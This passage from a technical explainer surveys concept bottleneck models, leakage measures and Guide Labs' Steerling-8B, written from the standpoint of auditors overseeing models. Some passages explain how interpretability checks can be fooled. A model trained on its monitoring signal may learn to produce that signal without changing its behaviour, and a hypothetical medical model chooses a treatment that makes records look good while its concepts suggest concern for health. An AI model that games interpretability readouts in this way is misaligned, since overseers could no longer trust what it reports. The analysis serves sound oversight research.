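where *i* runs over the training examples and *j* over the concepts. *L*_Y measures the error in the answer, *L*_C measures the error in a concept, and *λ* sets how much concept errors count. If *λ* is zero, nothing ties the scores to their names and the model is an ordinary network. As *λ* becomes very large, the result approaches sequential training.

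Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change to the weights would reduce the error in the answer by 0.05 and raise the error in the concepts by 0.03. Joint training favours the change if 0.03*λ* is less than 0.05, that is, if *λ* is below about 1.67. The "bone spur" score then measures bone spurs slightly less accurately because that makes it more useful for predicting the grade.

The choice of training method made little difference on the knees. Sequential and joint training gave the error of about 0.42 reported earlier, and independent training gave 0.435. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the test pictures, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for both independent and sequential training. The birds' attributes nearly identify the species, so the gap probably comes more from the difficulty of predicting the attributes from photographs than from any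 missing concept.

The independently trained model improved most when Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted bird attributes with the true ones, presumably because its *f* had learned from true values. Corrections also helped on the knee X-rays, where correcting just two concepts per image lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A designer who expects experts to supervise the system therefore has a reason to accept a less accurate model that responds well to their corrections.

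Koh and colleagues also tested whether the restriction protects against misleading cues. They pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species appeared in one kind of scenery in training and another in testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. The attribute labels didn't describe scenery, so the bottleneck had less opportunity to rely on it.

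### What a concept score contains

A yes-or-no score is the easiest to audit because a person can check it against the picture. But it doesn't record uncertainty. If a branch hides the wing, the model must still label the wing black or not black.

A probability such as 0.6 preserves the doubt and usually makes the answer more accurate. It can also carry other information, because *f* can respond differently to 0.61 and 0.62 even if no one knows what the difference means. In their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues passed on the raw scores rather than the probabilities calculated from them. They therefore could not correct a concept by setting its score to one or zero, and had to pick a typically high or low value from the training data instead.

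Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) went further in *Concept Embedding Models*. For each concept, their network computes two lists of numbers from the image, *v*⁺ for the case where the concept is present and *v*⁻ for the case where it is absent, along with a probability *p* that it is present. It passes on the mixture

*v* = *p v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *v*⁻.

These models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary networks in several tests, including some with incomplete concept lists, and they still responded to corrections.

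They are plausibly more accurate because *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ both depend on the image, so they can contain details that the concept's name does not cover. This also makes them a poor choice for an auditor. If a radiologist sets the probability of a bone spur to zero, *f* receives *v*⁻, which still differs from one X-ray to the next. Two X-rays with identical probabilities for every concept can therefore get different grades, which the original design rules out.

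### Letting information bypass the concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a version with a side channel. They trained the concept-based classifier, froze it, and then trained a second predictor *r* on the original activations *h* to correct the remaining errors, so the answer became *f*(*ĉ*) + *r*(*h*). Fitting the concepts first made *r* less likely to duplicate them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 68.0%, nearly that of the original network. The hybrid is a good choice for someone who wants accuracy, but much of its success came from information outside the vocabulary, which is a concern for an auditor.

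A side channel may still help when the list of concepts is incomplete. Without one, joint training rewards the model for packing the missing information into the named scores. A side channel can carry that information instead, which may keep it out of the scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposed combining yes-or-no concepts with a side channel for this reason.

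A wide side channel is risky because the model can use it to bypass the named concepts. Designers can narrow the channel, penalise its use or switch it off at random during training to keep the model from depending on it, but what remains in the channel may still be important. If a superhuman system relies on considerations that people lack, it is still better to have them in the side channel than in scores with misleading names, because an auditor knows that the channel's contents are unnamed.

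### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that designers generally have to give up accuracy for interpretability. Her example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A learned list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool used by courts in Florida, on the same data. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

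Rudin expects such cases to be common because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If *f** is the best available model and *L* measures error, the "Rashomon set" contains every model with

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + *θ*

for some small tolerance *θ*. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand. She adds a practical argument. People who can follow a model's reasoning notice errors in the data and correct them, so an interpretable model may end up more accurate than the opaque one it replaced.

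Most of her evidence comes from tables in which every column already has a meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. The model therefore does not have to extract concepts from pixels or text, the step at which post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks lose accuracy. Her argument about the size of the set also works best for noisy outcomes. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things that no record contains, so a more elaborate model can gain little accuracy. A chess position, by contrast, has a definite value, and small differences between positions can change it. The models that are almost as accurate as the best chess network might all use concepts that people lack.

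Rudin applies her claim to images as well as tables. Her group's *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. Its concepts are image fragments that nobody had to name, so such a design could show people a concept before they have a word for it. They might still misread the fragment, for example by noticing the shape of a wing when the network had matched its colour.

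The Rashomon set also makes explanation harder, because two models with nearly the same accuracy may give contradictory explanations of the same answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), from the San Francisco start-up Guide Labs, emphasises this problem. Guide Labs responds by fixing the vocabulary before training, so that explanations from every run use the same terms.

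### A language model with 33,000 supervised concepts

The designers of a bird classifier can list the features relevant to its one task, but a language model has to continue any text, which makes the relevant concepts harder to list. Early concept bottlenecks for language avoided this difficulty by staying within narrow domains. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025), for example, used concept lists written for particular tasks, such as judging reviews or sorting news stories. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (2025) scaled the approach to three billion parameters, but only for protein sequences, with concepts that were mostly known protein properties.

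In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. Almost everything known about its performance and interpretability comes from the company.

Its vocabulary began with 6.6 million documents, which Guide Labs cut into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with its topic, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. The company grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list, which includes some separately written labels, has 33,732 entries. The company classes only eight of them as alignment-relevant.

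To check the names, Guide Labs gave raters lists of words typical of the passages assigned to a concept. The raters found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, they rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names written by other people. So the names usually suit the passages, but the study did not examine whether Steerling's internal variables match the names.

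The architecture changes the last stage of an otherwise familiar network. At each position in a text, a language model produces a list of numbers *h*, called the hidden state. For every possible next word *y*, the final layer multiplies *h* by a list of weights *W*_y and adds up the results, which gives the word's score. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

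*h* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + *ε*.

The first sum covers the supervised concepts. Each has an activation *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a fixed list of numbers *K*ᵢ, which training sets once for all texts. The second sum covers 101,196 further concepts, which the model found without labels, and *ε* is the residual, whatever the two sums leave over. Since the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score of a word splits in the same way:

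score(*y*) = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*_y) + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*_y) + *ε* · *W*_y.

If "Risk and Danger" has an activation of 0.5, and its list multiplied by the weights for "diversify" gives 2, the concept adds exactly 1 to that word's score. The finished model uses at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts at each position, so there are few enough contributions to inspect.

In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The concepts "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contribute most to part of the reply. "Small Number Representations" also contributes, perhaps because the reply is a numbered list. These concepts explain why the reply contains words about risk, but not why it advises against the purchase, since a reply in favour of buying would also mention risk and investing. The company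 acknowledges that most of its concepts describe what a passage is about.

### How Steerling learns its concepts

Guide Labs trained the network and its concepts together on a sum of four errors:

*L* = *L*_text + *λ*₁*L*_concept + *λ*₂*L*_rec + *λ*₃*L*_indep.

The first is the error in predicting missing words. The second compares the supervised activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage and does not show which words express the concept, so the model calculates the probability that concept *c* occurs at least once,

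*P*_c = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − *k*_c,t),

where *t* runs over the positions in the passage. If two words have activations of 0.5 and the rest have none, the probability for the passage is 0.75. The third error pushes the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever part of the hidden state the correct supervised concepts would leave over. The fourth penalises correlation between the supervised and discovered parts, to discourage them from carrying the same information.

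The company also moved gradually from independent towards joint training. Early on, it replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones when computing the output. It reduced the chance of replacement to one half during the main run and to zero in a shorter final stage.

A trial on a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, shows why the timing matters. When the company stopped the replacement early, the model's concepts matched their names less closely, but it predicted text just as well, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have missed the problem. A language model rated the match based on the words that each concept promotes most, and the average rating fell from about 3.7 to about 2.6 out of 5.

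The December 2025 version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, so the final layer received only the supervised and discovered concepts. In a later trial, again on the smaller model, Guide Labs found that without the residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation from four options, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so leaving out the residual removed nearly half of the model's gain over chance. The company kept the residual in Steerling and discouraged its use by randomly dropping it during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%.

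### Performance against other models

Guide Labs compares Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with at least about twice as much computation as Steerling. The first column of scores below is the company's average over seven tests. The second is the average without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling | Average of seven tests (%) | Average without GSM8K (%) |
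|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling scored higher than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but ten points lower than LLaDA, so the company's statement that it is ahead of the models trained on comparable budgets is only partly correct. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% after a final stage of training that included much more mathematics. The table therefore reflects the choice of training data at least as much as the effect of adding concepts.

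Pairs of models that differ only in the concept module are better evidence. In Guide Labs' experiments, the models with concepts predicted text slightly worse than those without, and the gap did not widen as training computation increased. The company describes the loss in performance as small and fixed. However, the paired runs used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and Steerling used roughly 250 times as many. A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. That supports the forecast for models with concepts, but calculating the gap at Steerling's size also requires knowing how the same model would have performed without the concept module.

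Even a penalty that stayed fixed in these experiments might not stay fixed for a superhuman system. Steerling answered 46.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. This is far below expert level, so we can infer little from its results about tasks that require more than experts know.

### How much the concepts contribute

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that more than 84% of the contribution to the model's word scores comes from its concepts and the rest from the residual. The later technical report gives 87.6%. Both figures combine the discovered concepts with the supervised ones, whose names were fixed in advance, so they don't show how much the supervised concepts contribute. If, for some word, the supervised concepts contributed 1 unit, the discovered concepts 6 and the residual 1, the concepts'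 combined share would be 87.5%, but the supervised concepts would account for only 12.5%.

The reading therefore depends partly on how well people can name the discovered concepts. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs multiplies each concept's list *U*ⱼ by the weights of every word in the model's vocabulary and looks at the words that score highest. If they share a theme, the theme becomes the label. Examples include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, typing errors and damaged text characters. On the company's own measure of coherence, most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, against 0.35 to 0.45 for the supervised ones. A language model rated the two groups as similarly clear and useful, but it was given only their top words and labels.

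This method names a concept by what it makes the model more likely to write. It does not identify what activates the concept, so one that promotes British spellings might respond to London addresses, formal prose or something without a name. The labels for the 101,196 discovered concepts also cannot describe that many independent distinctions, because Guide Labs saved memory by building all the concepts' lists from 256 shared patterns. Most of the lists must therefore be mixtures of others.

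A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that training a model to match labelled concepts may make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. The post compares this to training a system on the signal people use to monitor it, which some alignment researchers call "the most forbidden technique". The system may then learn to produce the right signal without changing what the signal was supposed to reveal.

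Guide Labs can reply that each concept's contribution is a real term in the sum that produces the word score. This does not fully answer the objection, because the sum is exact for any set of activations, including wrong ones. The residual *ε* is whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. If the model had computed an activation of 0.9 for "Risk and Danger" instead of 0.5, with the same hidden state, the residual would have changed to compensate and every word score would have stayed the same.

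Whether the concepts matter therefore depends on how training shaped the hidden state, and only experiments can show that. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. This is consistent with the damage seen in the smaller model, which had to learn without a residual from the start. The result suggests that the concepts together carry most of what those tests require, but again it does not show how much the supervised concepts contribute and how much the discovered ones do.

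Guide Labs also tested whether adding a concept's list to the hidden state makes the model write about that concept. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. The company then trained the model specifically to respond to added concepts, and the average presence of the chosen concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model can therefore learn to respond to these signals, which is useful for control, but this does not establish that the same signals guided its output when nobody was adding them.

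Independent evidence is scarce, but outsiders can examine the released model. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer describes running it on a desktop machine. A useful outside test would change the activation of one supervised concept, holding everything else fixed, including the residual, in cases where, judging by the concept's name, this should lead to a different decision. The test would need to check whether the model's recommendation changes, not just its topic.

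Even a successful test of that kind would cover only the last step. Steerling computes its hidden state in 32 layers, and the concepts describe only the result of the last one. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the whole model is understandable. The knee model also has a part that the concepts don't describe, the encoder *g*, but it computes the grade afterwards, from the concepts. In Steerling, the earlier layers may already have determined the decision. A medical model could choose, halfway through its layers, the treatment that makes a patient's records look best. By the last layer it might only be working out how to word the recommendation, and "patient health" would be active because the sentence is about health.

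## Measuring how much of a decision the named concepts carry

One cannot tell from a concept bottleneck's accuracy whether its list of concepts is complete enough for the task, or whether its concept scores leak information from outside the list. Completeness depends only on the list and the task, so a designer can estimate it before training a bottleneck, but leakage depends on what a particular trained model encodes in its scores.

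### What the list leaves out

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it to state when a list is complete:

I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0.

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *X* is the input, and *C* stands for the true values of all the named concepts. The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". In words, a person who knew the true value of every named concept would learn almost nothing more about the answer from seeing the input.

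As a simplified example, suppose an input *X* contains two independent facts, *C* and *U*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct answer *Y* is 1 only if both are 1, so *Y* = *C* AND *U*. People have a name for *C* but not for *U*. Knowing *C* settles the answer when *C* is 0, but leaves one bit of uncertainty when *C* is 1, because the answer then equals *U*. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bit. The full input determines *Y*, so I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0.5 bit and the list of named concepts is incomplete.

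Someone who knows only *C* can be right in every case where *C* is 0 and in half the cases where *C* is 1, which gives 75% accuracy at best. Always answering 0 is also right 75% of the time, so knowing the named concept doesn't improve accuracy. But it does remove 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so it helps to report both measures.

### How a correct score can carry something else

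Suppose a developer trains a bottleneck on this task, with a single score for *C* and no side channel. The concept encoder outputs 0.05 when *C* is 0. When *C* is 1, it outputs 0.90 if *U* is 0 and 0.95 if *U* is 1. An auditor who counts any score above 0.5 as "present" will find that the model predicts *C* correctly every time. The label predictor answers 1 whenever the score is above 0.925, so the model also predicts *Y* with 100% accuracy, even though *C*, its only named concept, supports just 75%.

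The trick fails if an expert replaces each score with the true value of *C*, 1 or 0. Every case with *C* = 1 then lies above the cut at 0.925, so the model outputs 1 for all of them, including those where *U* is 0. Its accuracy falls to 75%, even though every value the expert entered was correct.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of leakage, a classification set out in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). Leakage about the task means that a concept's score *Ĉ*ᵢ tells more about the answer than the true concept does:

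I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*).

In the example, these are 0.81 and 0.31 bit. Leakage between concepts means that the score tells more about another named concept than the true value would:

I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > I(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ).

If people had a name for *U* and it had its own score, the score for *C* would still contain 0.5 bit about *U*, although the two facts are independent. This can help a model by providing a backup when the score for *U* is poor, but correcting one score may also leave the same mistake elsewhere.

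### How researchers found leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error of between 0.59 and 0.80 in predicting the grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottlenecks, which had to predict the concept from the X-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the bottleneck's own score, almost as good as the 0.42 that the same training achieved with all ten concepts. That single score apparently held most of the information about the grade that the network could extract from the X-ray.

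Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe option. They thought sequential training roughly matched the true concepts, but in their figures, nine of the ten sequential models had slightly lower errors than the predictor given the true concepts.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed with handwritten digits that an encoder can leak even when it is trained without any information about the task. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every picture. Predictions based on those values could be no better than 50% accurate, but a sequentially trained model reached 69%.

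This works because the encoder's score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. A 9 might get 0.08 and a 0 might get 0.001, and the label predictor can learn that pictures scoring near 0.08 are more often odd. The score correlated strongly (−0.72) with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most, and a predictor given only that position got 86% of the answers right. Any encoder that outputs graded scores will reveal extra information like this, whether or not its designer intended it.

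Leakage grew when Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that mattered. They generated data from three independent numbers and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had named scores for the signs of only the first two numbers. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the true signs of those two numbers give 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the third number at about 0.75, which a score carrying only its named concept could not do.

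In this experiment, the researchers also tested whether a side channel, an unlabelled unit added to hold the third sign, would draw information about that sign out of the named scores. The unit did not reliably align with the third sign, and sometimes it held information about the two named signs instead. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated also failed, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

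Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the information hidden in its decimals. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* argues that a model with rounded scores cannot leak, by definition, if its encoder learns the concepts without regard to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues were more doubtful because they found that even a modest number of randomly drawn, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a good deal about a picture. Both positions can hold if leakage means only the information a score carries beyond its true label. But the condition on the encoder matters, because rounded scores can carry hidden information in their mistakes. In the AND example, a rounded score that is 1 only when *C* and *U* are both 1 would be wrong about *C* in a quarter of cases but would still give the answer perfectly.

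### Why training does not prevent it

The usual training objective trains each score to predict its concept but includes no penalty for encoding other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, conclude that the design's name is misleading. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept could be predicted from it.

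The argument also points to a difficulty with concept interventions, because setting a concept to "present" requires knowing which score means "present". In the AND example no single score does, since the encoder uses 0.90 or 0.95 depending on *U*. Koh and colleagues used a typically high value, but this is only a convention, and an expert who enters that value unknowingly makes a claim about *U*.

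Almudévar and colleagues propose an additional penalty that makes every score predictable from its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent, whatever else the input contains. In information terms, the penalty reduces I(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ), where *Z*ⱼ is the internal unit for concept *j*. If this quantity is zero, someone who knows the concept learns nothing more about the unit by seeing the input. In the AND example, the penalty would pull 0.90 and 0.95 together until the predictor could no longer distinguish them. Accuracy would then fall to 75%, because the concept list is still incomplete.

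### Whether leakage has to go

Most researchers who build these models regard leakage as a fault to eliminate. They argue that it makes corrections unpredictable, prevents users from reconstructing the model's reasoning from its scores, and lets the model exploit misleading cues. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees. He points out that complete lists of concepts are rare, since labels are expensive and designers cannot foresee every concept a task needs. If the named concepts do not contain enough information, an accurate model has to get the rest from another source, and people will not use an inaccurate one.

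He therefore proposes to control leakage, and calls it benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's internal representation has a part *C̄*ᵢ that an expert changes during a correction and a remainder *R*ᵢ that stays as it was. Sufficiency means that the remainders, taken together as *R*, contain whatever the list leaves out:

I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

Localization means that what a named concept contributes to the answer sits in the part that the expert can change:

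I(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −*i* stands for all the concepts except *i*.

In the AND example, the obvious design has one unit that encodes *C* and another that encodes *U*. The second unit supplies the missing 0.5 bit, so sufficiency holds. Localization does not quite hold, even though the two facts are perfectly separated. The true *C* provides 0.31 bit about the answer on its own, but the unit for *C* provides 0.5 bit once *U* is known, because *C* determines the answer whenever *U* is 1. A mismatch in this formula can therefore arise just because named and unnamed facts interact, even when no concept has spread into the wrong place.

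Localization is also hard to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga instead adds a loss, *L*_int, which measures the error in the answer after someone replaces every named concept with its true value. To keep this loss low, the model has to use the values experts write in, and it has to store the missing information where corrections will not erase it.

He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 named concepts. A model with almost no leakage, whose label predictor had learned from true concept values, identified 47.6% of the species correctly. A leakier model, with 500 additional unnamed units and a heavy training weight on *L*_int, identified 73.3%. The two predicted the named concepts about equally well, scoring 93.9% and 93.7% on a ranking measure where guessing scores 50%. The leakier model also gained more from corrections, so the field's usual measures would favor it.

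Researchers kept these 22 concepts from the 112 attributes in the original bird task and removed the rest to simulate an incomplete list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction and treats the original 112 as complete. People can therefore name the missing information, such as beak colour, and the 500 units may simply have relearned it. The experiment shows how much a model can gain from what its designers left out, but not that the gain came from anything people would struggle to describe.

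Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which concepts the two models relied on, using the five largest weights for each species in each model's final linear layer. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without *L*_int shared only 2.0 with the model that did not leak. The named concepts evidently kept their roles, but the comparison does not measure the combined weight of everything outside the top five. In a hypothetical case, five named concepts with weights of 2 would add up to 10, while 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.1 would add up to 50.

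Another of his results shows that a successful correction can prove little, because a network can learn to use the values people write into it even when the values it computes are an unreliable record of the concepts. He applied *L*_int to a set of internal units in an ordinary network, as though they were concept scores, without ever training the network to predict any concept. Corrections then improved its answers. The units came to reflect the concepts to some extent, with a mean ranking score of 80.8%, but far less well than the scores of a real bottleneck.

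#### Are partial explanations enough?

Espinosa Zarlenga finally argues that a leaky model still partly explains its answers, and that human experts often cannot explain theirs fully either. He sees no reason to prefer a model without leakage, because it gives at best the same partial explanation with lower accuracy. He adds that even this model cannot fully explain its predictions when its list of concepts is incomplete.

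That last point confuses the correct answer with the model's answer. In the AND example, a strict bottleneck cannot explain why the correct answer is 0 when *C* is 1 and *U* is 0. But the bottleneck model's own answer depends only on *C*, so an auditor who knows *C* and the label predictor can reconstruct it, even when it is wrong. With the leaky model, *C* determines the answer only when it is absent, because the answer is then always 0. In the half of cases where *C* is present, the answer could be either 0 or 1.

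Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what it is for. A birdwatcher who wants the species and a few reasons is better off with the accurate model. A bank that must show it did not use an applicant's religion needs to know that nothing outside the list of named concepts affected the decision, and a partial explanation cannot show that. The same applies to anyone who wants to infer a system's goals from its readings.

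### Corrections that do harm

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, showed that the two conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee that correcting a concept helps. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the paper's co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set *S* of concepts as the change in the average error,

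*η*(*S*) = *R*_S − *R*_∅,

where *R*_∅ is the error before any correction and *R*_S is the error after someone has replaced the concepts in *S* with their true values and left the side channel alone. A positive value means that true information has made the model worse.

As a simplified example, suppose a knee is diseased exactly when it has a bone spur, and glare in an X-ray reverses the model's spur score. The side channel registers glare, and the label predictor has learned to reverse the score back whenever glare is present, so the model is always right. If a radiologist then corrects a wrong spur score, the side channel still registers glare, so the predictor reverses the corrected score and gives the wrong answer. Both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold exactly in this example, because the side channel adds nothing to a true spur label and the spur score contains everything else.

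Verghese and colleagues prove a general version. For a numerical answer scored by squared error, they construct cases in which localization holds exactly, sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, and a correction still raises the error by any chosen amount. The proof shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

They trained models with side channels on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts. For each model, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the error after each correction. With *L*_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error on average, but in 91.2% of the runs the error rose above its starting value at some point. People rarely correct 50 concepts in a row, so an overseer would often stop partway, when the error might be higher than at the start.

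The harm was mostly small. The largest rise on a path averaged 0.0054, compared with an average rise of 0.0198 after all the corrections in models trained without *L*_int. A path also counts as harmful however slight the rise. The researchers then added a further loss, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the error:

*L*_mono = E[max(0, *ℓ*_{S∪{i}} − *ℓ*_S)].

Here *ℓ*_S is the error on one example after correcting the concepts in *S*, and *i* is the next concept to correct. This reduced the share of harmful paths to 51.4% and the average largest rise to 0.0004, without an important change in accuracy. Harm was greater for lists that left out more information about the species. This suggests that corrections are least dependable on the tasks where a superhuman system would have the most to add.

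The glare example also shows why training alone cannot remove every harmful correction. After the correction, the label predictor receives "spur" and "glare", the same pair it would receive for a healthy knee that the model had misread, so it cannot label both knees correctly. It could distinguish them only if the side channel changed along with the score.

Marcou and colleagues built a model in which correcting a named score also changes the unnamed units. It treats the scores and units as jointly distributed and learns their covariance, which describes how they vary together. When someone corrects a score, the model shifts every related unit by the amount the covariance predicts. If a unit usually rises by 0.6 when a score rises by 1, raising the score by 2 raises the unit by 1.2. They report that corrections are effective and that the model is more accurate than competing designs when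 the list of concepts is incomplete. But a correction is harder for an auditor to interpret, because the change in the answer combines the effect of the named concept with the effects of whatever the model associates with it.

### Switching off the side channel

When a model has an explicit side channel, one can measure directly how often its answers depend on it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, run each model twice. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the side channel's content with values drawn from its average distribution over the training data, so that it no longer carries anything about the particular input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the two answers agree:

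SIS = E[1(*y* = *ȳ*)],

where *y* is the normal answer, *ȳ* is the answer without the side channel, and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. This differs from the share of word scores that Guide Labs reports for Steerling, which does not show how many outputs would change.

The table applies the score to three designs for the AND example, alongside the earlier measures.

| Design | Accuracy on *C* | Accuracy on *Y* | Accuracy on *Y* after setting *C* to its true value | Agreement without side channel |
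|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure score for *C* | 100% | 75% | 75% | no side channel |
| Leaky score for *C* | 100% | 100% | 75% | no side channel |
| Pure score for *C*, with *U* in a side channel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Overwriting *C* can detect the leaky score but not the side channel, and switching off the side channel doesn't help detect the leaky score. Debot and Marra assume that designers have dealt with leakage by other means. This assumption matters if someone trains a model to have a high SIS, because information from the side channel may then move into the named scores.

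They trained models this way by penalising the difference between the two sets of answers. State-of-the-art models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the named concepts were sufficient. With the penalty, designers could choose how much accuracy to give up for how much independence, and sometimes the loss of accuracy was very small. On photographs of celebrities, a linear model reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also moved the largest weights for the answer "young" from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. A model may therefore use its side channel heavily even when it could be almost as accurate using it less.

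A model can also rely on a side channel because its label predictor is too simple, even when no concept is missing. Suppose the answer is 1 when exactly one of two named concepts is present. A label predictor that only adds up weighted scores cannot compute this rule, even though the list of concepts is complete. The side channel can help by supplying "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", both made entirely from named concepts. Debot and Marra saw the same pattern on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where predictors simple enough to read were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. A designer who finds a low SIS should try a more flexible label predictor before looking for new concepts.

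The score is least informative about rare decisions. A medical system might recommend an unnecessary operation for one patient in a hundred, and only because of its side channel. Its answers with and without the side channel would still agree in 99% of cases, so it would look almost independent of the side channel. Reporting agreement separately for each kind of answer would expose the problem. The score also depends on sample size for its precision. Debot and Marra's formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence for 1,000 test cases, not the 2 points in their worked example.

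### Tests to run, in order

Before there is a bottleneck, an auditor can estimate the concept list's completeness by training one predictor on the true concept values and an unrestricted one on the input, then comparing their accuracy. In the AND example, they would reach 75% and 100%. The list will look more complete than it is if the unrestricted predictor is poorly trained, and less complete if the concept predictor is. The gap in accuracy may also reflect an artefact rather than a missing concept.

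Once the bottleneck exists, the auditor can check whether it does better than its concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as this surplus:

*Λ* = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

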